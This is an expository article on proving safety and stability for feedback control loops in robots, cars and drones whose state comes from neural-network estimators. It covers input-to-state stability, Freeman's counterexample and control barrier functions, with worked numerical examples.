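# Safety and stability guarantees for control loops that use neural-network state estimators

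## A control loop that relies on a neural network's estimate of the state

A feedback controller steers a machine by comparing where it is with where it should be and issuing a correction, many times a second. To do this, it needs the machine's state, which is the set of quantities, such as position, heading and velocity, that determine how the machine will move under given commands. Cars, drones and mobile robots can rarely measure their full state directly, so a deep neural network often estimates it from camera images or from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Control theory has decades of theorems about loops with exact or slightly noisy state measurements, but a neural network usually comes with no bound on its error. Researchers working on safety and stability guarantees for these loops study what must be proved about the controller and the network to know how the whole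 machine behaves in the worst case.

### One cycle of the loop

In *Formally Correct Deep Perception For Cyber-Physical Systems*, Tabuada and Gharesifard (2025) tested a neural network that computes a small robot's location in a building from LiDAR scans of a single horizontal plane. They drove the robot along a route that ended where walls completely hid the starting point. The network performed well on average but sometimes performed badly.

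The robot is the plant, the physical system under control. Its state x consists of two coordinates on the floor plan and a heading. Its motion follows dx/dt = f(x, u), where the input u consists of a forward speed and a turning rate. The LiDAR sends out beams in many directions and returns the measurement y, a list of distances. As long as the surroundings stay fixed, the state determines the measurement, so y = h(x). Nobody can write down a formula for h, because it depends on every wall and chair in the building.

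The network does the reverse, computing an estimate x̂ of the state from the scan y. The estimation error is e = x̂ − x. The controller computes the input from the estimate, u = k(x̂), because it does not have access to the true state. The robot moves under that input for a fraction of a second and reaches a new state, where the LiDAR takes another scan. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, describes the same sequence with a fixed sampling period, during which the input stays constant.

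Since x̂ = x + e, the whole cycle fits into one line:

dx/dt = f(x, k(x + e)).

The single term e now represents the combined effect of the LiDAR, the building and the network. When e = 0, this is the loop that the control engineer designed and proved things about. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) likewise starts from the observation that safety and stability guarantees often rely on accurate state estimates, and that estimation error degrades those guarantees.

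The equation y = h(x) is an idealisation. Two identical corridors produce identical scans, so no network can determine from the scan alone which one the robot is in. A single scan also contains no information about velocity. The surroundings can change too, for example when people walk past a LiDAR or the light changes in front of a camera.

### Stability and safety

An equilibrium is a state x* at which the plant stays put under its controller, so that f(x*, k(x*)) = 0. A drone hovering at its assigned point is at an equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a plant starting within δ of x* remains within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby states also converge to x*. Cothren, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2022), in *Online Optimization of Dynamical Systems With Deep Learning Perception*, assume a stronger version,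 exponential stability, which puts a rate on the convergence:

‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ c ‖x(0) − x*‖ e^(−at), with constants c and a greater than zero.

A control loop is safe if its state x(t) stays within a set S of allowed states, chosen by the designer, at every time t ≥ 0. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu et al., 2025) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis using a camera. A network estimates the aircraft's cross-track error, which is its sideways distance from the centreline. The aircraft is safe as long as the actual distance is at most d, a limit set by the width of the pavement.

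A stable loop can be unsafe. Suppose a steering controller makes a car's sideways position p, in metres from the centre of its lane, obey p″ = −p − 2p′. Every solution decays exponentially, so the centre is a stable equilibrium. But a car that starts at the centre with a sideways velocity of 3 metres per second follows p(t) = 3t·e^(−t), which peaks after one second at about 1.1 metres. If the edge of the lane is 1 metre from the centre, the car leaves the lane, even though it later converges to the centre. The constant c in the exponential bound allows for this overshoot.

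A safe loop also doesn't have to be stable. Suppose a robot's position p relative to the midline of a corridor obeys dp/dt = p − p³, with walls 2 metres away on either side. The velocity is −6 at p = 2 and +6 at p = −2, so a robot that starts between the walls never reaches them. But the midline is an unstable equilibrium, and a robot that starts one centimetre off it drifts away and settles one metre to the side.

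A designer who wants both safety and stability has to prove each one. Wang and colleagues warn that a robust controller may preserve asymptotic stability while unbounded perception error still takes the machine through unsafe states.

### Residual networks, training error and test error

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, its layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and passes every component through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. In an ordinary feedforward network the result replaces the vector that came in. In a residual network the layer adds its result to that vector instead:

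zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + sᵢ σ(Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the vector entering layer i, σ applies the activation function to each component, and training sets the numbers in sᵢ, Wᵢ and bᵢ. The path that carries zᵢ past the layer unchanged is a skip connection. Engineers introduced skip connections because very deep networks were hard to train, as *On the space-time expressivity of ResNets* (2019) recounts.

Control theorists also like the formula because, with the layer number as time, each layer moves z by a small step, as a computer does when it simulates a differential equation. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) treats a residual network as the discretisation of a continuous-time control system. The weights are the control input, and training means finding inputs that carry each training example from its measurement to its state. Gharesifard (2022) notes in *Universal approximation power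 of deep residual neural networks* that this steering problem is unusual because the same sequence of inputs has to move all the examples at once.

Training starts from N samples, each a measurement yᵢ together with the true state xᵢ that produced it. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error over the samples,

(1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂(yᵢ)‖².

This average is the training error. A network can do well on its training samples and poorly elsewhere, so engineers hold some samples back and compute the same average on those to get the test error.

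A low test error is good evidence about typical performance, but it does not establish a worst-case error bound, which is a number that the size of the error never exceeds anywhere in the operating domain. A low average error can include large individual errors. With 10,000 samples and a root-mean-square error of 5 centimetres, a single sample may be off by 5 metres. A finite set of samples also does not, by itself, show how large the error is for measurements between them. Gharesifard describes controlling the network's behaviour between samples as a major remaining step, even if the network reproduces every sample.

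### Why a small average error does not protect the loop

Yamamoto, Marchi and Tabuada (2026) show the gap with real data in *PESTO*. They tested GeoTransformer, a neural network that aligns two LiDAR scans by computing the rotation and shift between the places where the sensor took them. LiDAR localisation depends on this step. On a benchmark recorded from a car, GeoTransformer aligned 99% of the pairs to within 10 degrees and 3 metres. Their own geometric algorithm, also called PESTO, involves no learning and aligned 85%. They then aligned each new scan from one drive with the same initial scan. While the car was turning left at an intersection, GeoTransformer aligned scan 48 correctly but got scan 49 badly wrong, although the two scans cover almost the same area.

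PESTO aligned both, so scan 49 evidently contained enough information. The network had also trained on pairs taken at least 10 metres apart, so distance alone does not explain its failure, and Yamamoto and colleagues found no discernible reason for it. This was only one drive, and on the benchmark PESTO failed far more often than the network did. But the failure is a problem for a proof, because it shows that a correct answer on one scan does not guarantee a correct answer on a nearly identical one. Yamamoto and colleagues add that most alignment algorithms fail silently, with nothing in the output to distinguish a terrible answer from a good one.

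In a control loop, a failure like this can cause a crash while barely changing the estimator's mean error. Suppose a small drone flies along a corridor with half a metre of clearance on each side. It scans ten times a second and corrects its offset p from the midline by moving sideways with velocity u = −p̂, where p̂ is the estimate of p. It starts on the midline, and then three scans in a row yield estimates that are 2 metres too large. The drone is at −0.20 metres a tenth of a second after the first bad scan, at −0.38 after the second, and would be at −0.54 after the third, so it hits the wall. Averaged over the 36,000 scans in an hour of operation, these three errors raise the mean error by 0.17 millimetres.

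A single bad scan would have moved the drone 20 centimetres, and correct estimates would then have brought it back. The harm from a rare error depends on how long the error lasts and how much room there is, and the mean error doesn't measure either of these.

A subtler problem is that in operation the network's errors influence which states the machine reaches, and so which measurements arrive next, whereas test samples come from states chosen in advance. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) analysed this for a car with a dashboard camera. Its bound on the network's error is tight near the states in the training data and loosens with distance from them. A wrong estimate moves the car off its usual line, the camera then takes pictures unlike those in training, the next estimate may be worse, and the car may move further off.

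Suppose the corridor drone's estimation error is at most 0.1 + S|p| metres, where S is the rate at which the estimates deteriorate away from the midline. If S is below 1, the drone's offset approaches 0.1/(1 − S) metres in the worst case. For S = 0.5 that is 0.2 metres, which is harmless. For S = 0.9 it is 1 metre, and the drone hits the wall well before reaching that offset. For S of 1 or more, the worst-case offset has no limit. Dean and colleagues impose a similar condition. Their controller keeps the car near the training data, which keeps the error small, and the two bounds together must form a contraction, so that a deviation shrinks on each trip round the loop.

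Perception faults have disrupted real flights, including those of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which navigated by camera using a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* concerns its sixth flight, on May 22, 2021. About 54 seconds in, according to Fierce Sensors' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely*, a single image from the navigation camera went missing, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. The helicopter oscillated by up to 20 degrees before landing safely. Flight 72, a brief vertical hop to 12 metres, ended with severe damage to the rotor blades. NASA investigators consider a lack of texture on the ground the most likely cause. These faults involved timing and terrain, so they are not evidence of how often neural networks fail, but they show how a sensing fault can disturb the motion of the whole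 vehicle.

### The two-part argument

The way out is to prove one thing about the controller and another about the estimator.

The controller must tolerate estimation error: if the error's size never exceeds some number E, the state must end up within a distance of the equilibrium that shrinks to zero as E does, however the error varies over time. The formal version of this requirement is input-to-state stability (ISS). The estimator must have a worst-case error bound, a number E that the size of x̂ − x never exceeds at any state in the operating domain. Together, these two conditions cover every trajectory that remains in the domain, including those caused by the estimation errors themselves. One must still check that errors of size up to E cannot push the machine out of the domain.

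The drone passes this test if its estimation error never exceeds 0.4 metres. Each correction leaves it with nine tenths of its old offset plus at most a tenth of 0.4 metres, so a drone that starts within 0.4 metres of the midline stays within that distance and never reaches the wall, which is 0.5 metres from the midline. This holds however often the errors occur, even if they all point the same way.

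Much of the appeal is that the neural network and the rest of the system can be treated separately. Mitra and colleagues explain that once the estimates keep to a specified relation with the true state, decades of existing verification methods apply to the rest of the system. They also note that a single error bound for all conditions works in fairly stationary surroundings but becomes too restrictive as the surroundings vary more.

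Matteo Marchi, Jonathan Bunton, Bahman Gharesifard and Paulo Tabuada posed the problem in this two-part form in 2021, in *Safety and Stability Guarantees for Control Loops With Deep Learning Perception*. Cothren and colleagues describe the result as input-to-state stability for continuous-time systems in which deep networks approximate observers and controllers. Dean and colleagues had already combined a learned perception map and its error bound with a robust controller for known linear systems, but their bound held only near the training data. Also in 2021, *Training deep residual networks for uniform approximation guarantees*, by Marchi, Gharesifard and Tabuada, showed how to bound a residual network's worst-case test error from its training error by constraining the weights during training.

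The claim about the estimator is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues, for instance, bound how much a disturbed image can change a network's estimate, but they assume that the network is exact when the image is clean and concede that bounding its own inaccuracy is very challenging in general. Tabuada makes the same distinction in the abstract of *Formally Correct Deep Perception For Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project that the US National Science Foundation funded at the University of California, Los Angeles from June 2022 to May 2025. According to the abstract, engineers can analyse how erroneous estimates affect a control loop, but know much less about how large a deep network's errors are.

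The project aimed to provide those error bounds in two ways. Correctness-by-training uses monotone networks, in which no output component decreases when the inputs increase. One can prove deterministic bounds on these networks' error away from the training samples, though they are harder to train. Correctness-by-supervision adds a supervisor, an algorithm with its own proven error bound that overrides the network's estimate when it strays too far. Tabuada and Gharesifard tried this with their LiDAR robot's localisation network, using a geometric algorithm named PASTA to bound the network's output and so limit its worst-case error.

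## Input-to-state stability with respect to estimation error

Simple arithmetic was enough to bound the corridor drone's offset, but few plants are that simple. Control theorists needed a definition of error tolerance that fits any loop of the form dx/dt = f(x, k(x + e)), and Eduardo Sontag introduced one in 1989, called input-to-state stability (ISS). The input is any external signal that acts on the loop. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives estimation errors as one example.

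### The definition

Control theorists write such bounds with two classes of functions. A function γ of one non-negative variable belongs to class K if it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. A function β(r, t) belongs to class KL if it is of class K in r at every fixed time t, and decreases to zero as t grows for every fixed r. For example, 1.5s is of class K in s, and r·exp(−2t) is of class KL. (The exponential function appears here as exp, since e denotes the estimation error.)

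Place the equilibrium at x = 0 and write |x| for the distance from it. The loop is ISS with respect to e if there are a β of class KL and a γ of class K such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|e|)

for every initial state, every bounded error signal and every time t ≥ 0. Here sup|e| is the largest size that the error has reached up to time t. The β term covers the effect of the starting point, which dies out. The γ term stays, and the function γ is the gain: it says how large a lasting deviation an error of a given size can cause.

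The inequality assumes nothing about the error except its size, so unlike a guarantee for independent, zero-mean noise, it covers a neural network's errors.

The effect of past errors also fades, because the inequality applies from any starting time, with the state at that time as the initial state. If the error shrinks to zero, the state therefore converges to the equilibrium, however large the error once was.

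The ISS inequality allows arbitrary functions β and γ, although a linear loop would need only constants. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* justifies this by changing coordinates. A stable linear system satisfies |x(t)| ≤ c|x(0)|exp(−λt) + c·sup|e| for some constants c and λ. Describing the same system in nonlinearly stretched coordinates turns the constants into functions, and the result is the ISS inequality. Stability should not depend on the choice of coordinates, so the definition has to allow for these functions.

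### A loop with a gain of 3/2

Consider the plant dx/dt = x + u. Without control, any deviation doubles about every 0.7 time units. The feedback u = −3x̂ = −3(x + e) turns the loop into

dx/dt = −2x − 3e,

with the solution

x(t) = exp(−2t)·x(0) − 3 ∫₀ᵗ exp(−2(t − s))·e(s) ds.

The integral of exp(−2(t − s)) from 0 to t never exceeds 1/2, so

|x(t)| ≤ exp(−2t)·|x(0)| + (3/2)·sup|e|.

This loop is ISS with a gain of 3/2, so an estimation error of at most 0.1 leaves a lasting deviation of at most 0.15. A constant error of −0.1 produces exactly that deviation, because dx/dt = −2x + 0.3 is zero at x = 0.15. No smaller gain would therefore be correct.

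The gain depends on the feedback. With u = −kx̂ and k greater than 1, the loop becomes dx/dt = −(k − 1)x − ke and its gain is k/(k − 1). All of these controllers stabilise the plant when the estimate is exact, but weaker feedback magnifies estimation errors more, with a gain of 101 for k = 1.01, 3 for k = 1.5, and 1.1 for k = 11.

No choice of k reduces the gain to 1. With a constant error of −0.1, the estimate is zero when the state is 0.1, so the controller applies no input and the state keeps moving away from zero.

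In a digital controller, raising k lowers the gain only up to a point. If the controller receives ten estimates per time unit and holds the control input constant between them, the gain falls to about 1.1 near k = 10.5, then rises to 3 at k = 15 because each correction overshoots. Above k = 20, the loop is unstable even with perfect estimates.

### The Lyapunov test

Most nonlinear loops have no explicit solution. Engineers instead look for a function V(x) that behaves like an energy: it is smooth, zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as |x| does. V is an ISS-Lyapunov function if, along every trajectory,

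dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|e|),

where α and σ are unbounded functions of class K. The α term drains the energy and the σ term is the most that the error can add. When the state is far out compared with the error, the drain wins and V falls, so the state comes back to a region whose size depends on the error.

For the running example, take V = x²/2. Then

dV/dt = −2x² − 3xe ≤ −x² + (9/4)e²,

since −3xe is never more than x² + (9/4)e². The right-hand side is −2V + (9/4)e², so V ends up no larger than (9/8)·sup|e|², and |x| no larger than (3/2)·sup|e|. The test recovers the exact gain without solving the equation. It is usually less precise than this.

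Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a loop is input-to-state stable (ISS) if and only if it has an ISS-Lyapunov function V. The theorem does not provide a method for finding V, so a failed search means either that the loop is not ISS or that the search missed V.

*New characterizations of input-to-state stability* (Sontag and Wang, 1996) added further equivalent conditions. Under one of them, which Sontag calls a superposition principle, a loop is ISS if and only if it is stable without errors and its state, from every starting point, eventually comes within γ(sup|e|) of the equilibrium. An engineer can check these two properties separately, and neither involves the speed of convergence.

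Bounded-input bounded-output stability is much weaker than ISS. It requires only that bounded errors cause bounded outputs, and the output bound can be arbitrarily large. An ISS loop must also return to its equilibrium when the error is zero, because γ(0) = 0. The corridor robot with dp/dt = p − p³ meets the first requirement but not the second. If a bounded error is added to the right-hand side, p stays bounded because −p³ dominates when |p| is large. But even with no error, the robot settles a metre from the midline.

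The ISS bound depends on the largest estimation error, so one very bad estimate can determine the bound for a whole run. Sontag also describes integral ISS, which replaces the largest error with an integral of γ(|e|) over time. This suits errors that come in rare, short bursts. His example, dx/dt = −arctan(x) + e, is integral ISS but not ISS, since a constant input of π/2 drives the state to infinity. If an estimator has even a small permanent bias, the integral grows without limit and the bound soon becomes useless.

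### A controller that works only with the true state

With e = 0, the ISS inequality reduces to |x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t), so every ISS loop is globally asymptotically stable when the estimate is exact. Its state then converges to the equilibrium from every starting point. The converse is false, because a controller that guarantees global asymptotic stability with the true state can fail badly when the estimate is slightly wrong.

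Take the plant dx/dt = x³ + u with the feedback u = −x̂³ − x̂. When the estimate is exact, the cubes cancel and leave dx/dt = −x, as good a loop as anyone could want. Now let the estimate be too low by a constant 0.1. The loop becomes

dx/dt = x³ − (x − 0.1)³ − (x − 0.1) = 0.3x² − 1.03x + 0.101.

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0.101 and x = 3.33, and negative in between. The state settles at 0.101 from any start below 3.33. If it starts above 3.33, it grows ever faster and reaches infinity in finite time, which takes about 1.8 time units from x = 4.

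The controller tries to cancel x³ by subtracting a slightly smaller cube, which leaves an outward push of roughly 0.3x². This push is negligible close to the equilibrium but exceeds the restoring term −x far from it. Tests near the equilibrium would not reveal the problem, because the lasting deviation there is about equal to the estimation error, which is better than in the running example.

A stronger cubic term in the controller makes the loop ISS. Let u = −2x̂³ − x̂, and suppose that |x| ≥ 5|e|. Then x̂ has the same sign as x and at least 0.8 times its magnitude, so 2x̂³ is at least 1.024 times x³ in magnitude. This exceeds the plant's cubic term, so |x| decreases. The ISS gain is therefore at most 5s. The table compares the two controllers under constant errors.

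| Constant error | u = −x̂³ − x̂ | u = −2x̂³ − x̂ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | settles at 0.01 from starts below 33.3, otherwise escapes | settles at 0.01 |
| −0.1 | settles at 0.101 from starts below 3.33, otherwise escapes | settles at 0.101 |
| −0.4 | escapes from every start | settles at 0.6 |
| −1 | escapes from every start | settles at about 4.6 |

The right-hand column also shows why the gain has to be a function rather than a constant. Increasing the error tenfold, from −0.1 to −1, increases the deviation about 46-fold. The drawback of the stronger controller is its larger input, which at x = 3 is −57, compared with −30 for the other controller.

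The left-hand column describes a loop that is locally ISS, meaning that the inequality holds when the initial state and the errors are below certain limits. If the errors are at most 0.1, constant or not, every trajectory that starts within 3.33 of the equilibrium ends up within about 0.101 of it. This guarantee may be enough for a machine that never leaves a known region, but the designer must know the limits and prove that the machine stays within them.

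Real machines can often achieve only the local version, because their actuators saturate. If the input in the running example cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, no controller can bring the state back from beyond 1. The gain of 3/2 still holds if the state starts within 1 of the equilibrium and the errors stay below 2/3. *Further Constructions of Control-Lyapunov Functions and Stabilizing Feedbacks* gives a related example with disturbances. The system dx/dt = K(x) + d is not ISS for any bounded feedback K, because K cannot cancel a large enough constant d.

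### Why linear loops are safe from this

A linear plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu with feedback u = −Kx̂ gives the loop

dx/dt = (A − BK)x − BKe.

If the loop is stable without errors, all eigenvalues of A − BK have negative real parts and exp((A − BK)t) decays exponentially. The loop is then automatically ISS, with a gain of at most

‖BK‖ · ∫₀^∞ ‖exp((A − BK)s)‖ ds

times the size of the error. For the running example this is 3 · 1/2.

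The total effect of the estimation error e stays finite because e enters as a separate term. A given error has the same immediate effect on the state wherever the state is, and that effect then decays. In the cubic example, the state multiplies the error, so the immediate effect of a given error grows with the state's distance from the origin.

For a linear loop, ISS guarantees that a finite gain exists, but the gain may still be too large. Suppose the car with p″ = −p − 2p′ computes its sideways acceleration from estimates of its position and sideways velocity. Its lasting deviation is then at most the position error plus twice the velocity error. Errors of 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second can leave it 0.3 metres off centre, with 0.2 metres of that due to the velocity error.

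### Estimation errors and actuator errors

Much of the ISS literature concerns disturbances that add to the input, so that the plant receives k(x) + d. ISS with respect to these actuator errors does not imply ISS with respect to estimation errors. The cancelling controller for the cubic plant is a counterexample. An actuator error changes its loop to dx/dt = −x + d, which is ISS with a gain of 1, but an estimation error of 0.1 can send the state to infinity.

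Conversely, a controller can be ISS with respect to estimation error but not actuator error. Sontag considers the plant dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u with u = −2x/(x² + 1), which again gives dx/dt = −x without errors. A constant actuator error of 1 makes the state blow up in finite time. Even an actuator error that decays to zero, d(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), produces the unbounded trajectory x(t) = √(2t + 2) from x(0) = √2. But the controller is ISS with respect to the estimation error e, since |x| decreases at a rate of at least |x|/2 whenever |x| ≥ 4|e|.

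Actuator errors are generally easier to handle. Nešić and Sontag (1998), in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems with positive outputs*, recall that a simple redesign of the feedback makes a loop ISS with respect to actuator errors. In Sontag's example, subtracting another x from the input adds a term −x³ − x to the loop, which dominates any bounded actuator error when |x| is large. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* extends the result to plants that no continuous feedback can stabilise. No redesign of comparable generality exists for estimation errors, and Randy Freeman proved in 1995 that none is possible within one class of controllers.

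### Freeman's counterexample

In *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, Freeman constructed a plant that a smooth controller stabilises from every initial state when the state is known exactly. With any controller of the same kind, however, arbitrarily small sensor errors can drive the plant's state to infinity. Sanfelice and Teel give the plant's equations in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*.

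Its state x is a point in the plane. Rotate that point about the origin by an angle of −|x|² radians and call the result η = (η₁, η₂). In these coordinates the plant is simple:

dη₁/dt = −η₁
dη₂/dt = |η|²η₂ + u.

With the exact state, u = −|η|²η₂ − η₂ gives dη/dt = −η, so every trajectory converges to the origin. The rotation causes the problem because it turns faster with distance from the origin. Far out, two nearly identical states x can have opposite values of η₂ and so need opposite inputs.

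Suppose the true state has η = (0, r) with r large, and the estimate x̂ lies in the same direction from the origin but at distance √(r² + π). The rotation angles at x and x̂ then differ by π, so the estimate corresponds to η = (0, −√(r² + π)). Any continuous controller that stabilises the plant with exact states must apply a large positive input there, because the plant is pushing η₂ towards minus infinity. At the true state, that input pushes outwards, in the same direction as the plant's own motion, and the state escapes in finite time. The error that causes this is smaller than π/(2r), so the required error shrinks as the state moves away. If errors can reach 0.01, starting about 157 units from the origin is enough for the state to escape.

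The argument requires the controller to be continuous, time-invariant and memoryless, meaning that the input is a continuous function of the current estimate alone. The result therefore does not apply to controllers that depend on time, keep internal state or switch discontinuously.

The result is also global, so it covers arbitrarily distant initial states. Sanfelice and Teel note that for initial states in a fixed bounded region, any continuous stabilising controller on a continuous plant keeps the state bounded if the error is small enough. In the cubic loop, for example, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit on the initial state from 3.33 to 33.3. However, the permitted error may be tiny, and that accuracy may not be achievable with a given network.

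Freeman's plant is contrived, but the same limitation occurs in plants without spinning coordinates. Fah's *Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems* (1999) gives examples with a single state variable where time-invariant feedback also fails. A more familiar case is a robot that must pass an obstacle to reach a target. Somewhere in front of the obstacle, the controller has to switch between going left and going right. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove that if the controller uses only the current state estimate, even a discontinuous controller can be kept from ever bringing the robot to the target by arbitrarily small errors.

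### Controllers with a clock, a memory or a switch

Fah showed that periodic time-varying feedback restores ISS for one-dimensional plants in which the input enters linearly, if some continuous time-invariant feedback stabilises them without errors. Nešić and Sontag report that Freeman found a time-varying controller that makes his own example plant ISS. Sanfelice and Teel later built a switching controller for the same plant and wrote that they knew of no earlier controller that made it ISS, so the two accounts disagree about who solved the problem first.

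Nešić and Sontag show how memory helps in a problem where the sign is missing, as in Freeman's plant. Their plant is linear with n state variables, and its sensor returns only the absolute value of a noisy output. The controller repeats a cycle of four stages, each n samples long. It first applies no input and uses the readings to bound the size of the state. It then pushes the state hard in a known direction, into a region where the output must be positive. Now that the sign is known, it reconstructs the state from the next n readings, and finally it steers the reconstructed state to zero. If the error is large compared with the state, the push and reconstruction don't help, but the state still ends up within a fixed multiple of the error. A drawback is that the push leaves the state farther from zero than it started, which could be unacceptable for a machine near a wall.

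Sanfelice and Teel's controller works by trial and error. It pushes in one direction, with a force that grows with the measured size of the state, and reverses direction if that size has doubled since the last switch. They prove practical ISS, which is ISS up to a small residual deviation that the designer can choose. In a simulation of Freeman's plant with random noise, the state started about 2 units from the origin and ended up jumping around in a small region near it. However, with their parameters, the controller applies an input of about 1,450 when the measured size is 2, whereas the exact-state controller never needs more than 10 for a state of that size.

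These constructions establish what is possible in principle, but an engineer with an ordinary nonlinear machine is better served by a design method that guarantees ISS with respect to estimation error from the start. *Robust Control of Nonlinear Strict-feedback Systems with Measurement Errors* (Liu, Jiang and Hill, 2011) gives one for plants that form a chain, in which each state variable drives the one before it and the input drives the last. The standard method for such plants, backstepping, designs a control law for one link at a time and differentiates each law to obtain the next, which fails if the estimate jumps, as GeoTransformer's did between scans 48 and 49. Liu and colleagues therefore pass each measurement through a filter with a smooth output, and tune the filters and control laws so that no loop in the resulting network amplifies a disturbance. The designer can then make the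 gain from a measurement error in the first variable to that variable arbitrarily close to 1, and the gains from all other errors to it arbitrarily small, apart from a small constant in the bound.

In *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems With Limited Information Feedback*, Liberzon and Hespanha (2005) prove that coarse, sampled measurements suffice for stabilisation if the designer can find a feedback law that is input-to-state stable (ISS) with respect to measurement errors. Finding such a law is even harder when the sensor measures only part of the state and an observer has to estimate the rest. Liberzon (2008) called this a largely open problem in *Observer-based quantized output feedback control of nonlinear systems*.

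Digital control makes part of the problem easier. In discrete time the estimate x̂ = x + e itself follows

x̂⁺ = f(x̂ − e, k(x̂)) + e⁺,

where the plus sign marks the next sample and f now gives the next state. If f changes only a little when its first argument shifts by e, this is the error-free loop plus a small disturbance, and a controller that tolerates disturbances also tolerates estimation errors. In continuous time the same substitution brings in the derivative of e, which has no bound when the estimate jumps. *On robustness of constrained discrete-time systems to state measurement errors* proves an implication of this kind for a class of discrete-time loops. It allows discontinuous controllers, and so covers model predictive control, in which a computer chooses each input by optimising the plant's predicted motion over the next several steps.

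## From bounded error to guaranteed safety

An ISS bound limits the state's distance from the equilibrium at every moment, so it already contains a safety guarantee. Suppose that the safe states are those with |x| ≤ r and that the estimation error never exceeds E. Every trajectory whose start satisfies

β(|x(0)|, 0) + γ(E) ≤ r

is then safe, because β decreases with time. The price is a smaller set of allowed starts.

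The scalar loop dx/dt = −2x − 3e has a gain of 3/2. If the safe set is |x| ≤ 1 and errors are at most 0.1, the ISS bound gives |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| + 0.15, which guarantees safety for starts within 0.85 of the equilibrium. Starts between 0.85 and 1 are also safe. At x = 1 the velocity is −2 − 3e, which lies between −2.3 and −1.7, so the state moves inwards. By symmetry it also moves inwards at x = −1, so it cannot leave the interval. This boundary check works for errors up to 2/3. When the error limit is 2/3, the ISS bound guarantees safety only for a start at the equilibrium.

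The ISS bound is so cautious because it adds the largest effect of the start, which occurs at time zero, to the largest effect of the error, which builds up later. The exact solution gives

|x(t)| ≤ exp(−2t)·|x(0)| + (1 − exp(−2t))·(3/2)·E.

This is a weighted average of |x(0)| and (3/2)E, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. The loss is greater for loops that overshoot, because β(|x(0)|, 0) can be several times |x(0)|.

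### Forward invariance

A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. When the controller acts on an estimate, this has to hold for every error signal of size up to E. The general form of the check at x = ±1 is that the velocity must not point out of the set at any boundary point, for any allowed error.

A safe set can fail this check even with perfect estimates. For the car with p″ = −p − 2p′, the lane |p| ≤ 1 fails because the car can reach the edge while still moving outwards. The designer has to find a smaller set that also restricts the velocity. Let w = p + p′. Then dp/dt = w − p and dw/dt = −w, so the set where |p| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 1 passes the check. At p = 1 the position cannot increase, because w is at most 1, and at w = 1, w decreases. The starting state from which the car left its lane earlier has w = 3, so it is outside this set.

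Errors e₁ in the position and e₂ in the velocity change the second equation to dw/dt = −w − e₁ − 2e₂. The set therefore remains forward invariant as long as |e₁| + 2|e₂| ≤ 1. For errors of 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second, the left-hand side is 0.3.

### Control barrier functions

So far the controller was fixed and the task was to find an invariant set. Control barrier functions turn this around: the designer chooses the set and derives a restriction on the input that keeps the state in it. The plant has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and the safe set S consists of the states where a smooth function h is non-negative. By the chain rule,

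dh/dt = F(x) + G(x)u,

where F is the gradient of h times f, and G is the gradient of h times g. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state in S some input satisfies

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside S, h may fall quickly. On the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all. Engineers usually build this inequality into a safety filter, which takes the input that an ordinary controller proposes and applies the nearest input that satisfies the inequality.

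The filter needs the true state to guarantee safety. For the plant dx/dt = x + u with the safe set x ≤ 1, taking h = 1 − x and α(s) = s turns the inequality into u ≤ 1 − 2x. If the ordinary controller keeps pushing outwards, the filter applies u = 1 − 2x, so dx/dt = 1 − x and the state approaches 1 without crossing it. If the filter uses an estimate x̂ = x + e instead, it applies u = 1 − 2x̂, and the loop becomes dx/dt = 1 − x − 2e. With a constant error of e = −0.1, the state settles at 1.2, outside the safe set.

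*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) gives two reasons why filtering on the estimate is unsound. By the time the filter intervenes, the true state may already be one from which no input can prevent a violation. The error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it a second later. A fixed margin large enough for the largest error restricts the system more than necessary wherever the estimate is accurate.

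### Input-to-state safety

In the example an error of 0.1 causes a violation of 0.2, and halving the error would halve the violation. Romdlony and Jayawardhana developed a notion for this kind of graceful failure, input-to-state safety, on the model of Sontag's ISS, according to *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023). They specified a set of unsafe states for the system to avoid. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, restated the idea for a safe set. In their version, S is input-to-state safe if there is a class K function γ such that, for every error bound E up to some limit, the enlarged set

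{x : h(x) ≥ −γ(E)}

is forward invariant under all errors of size at most E. For the filter above, γ(E) = 2E.

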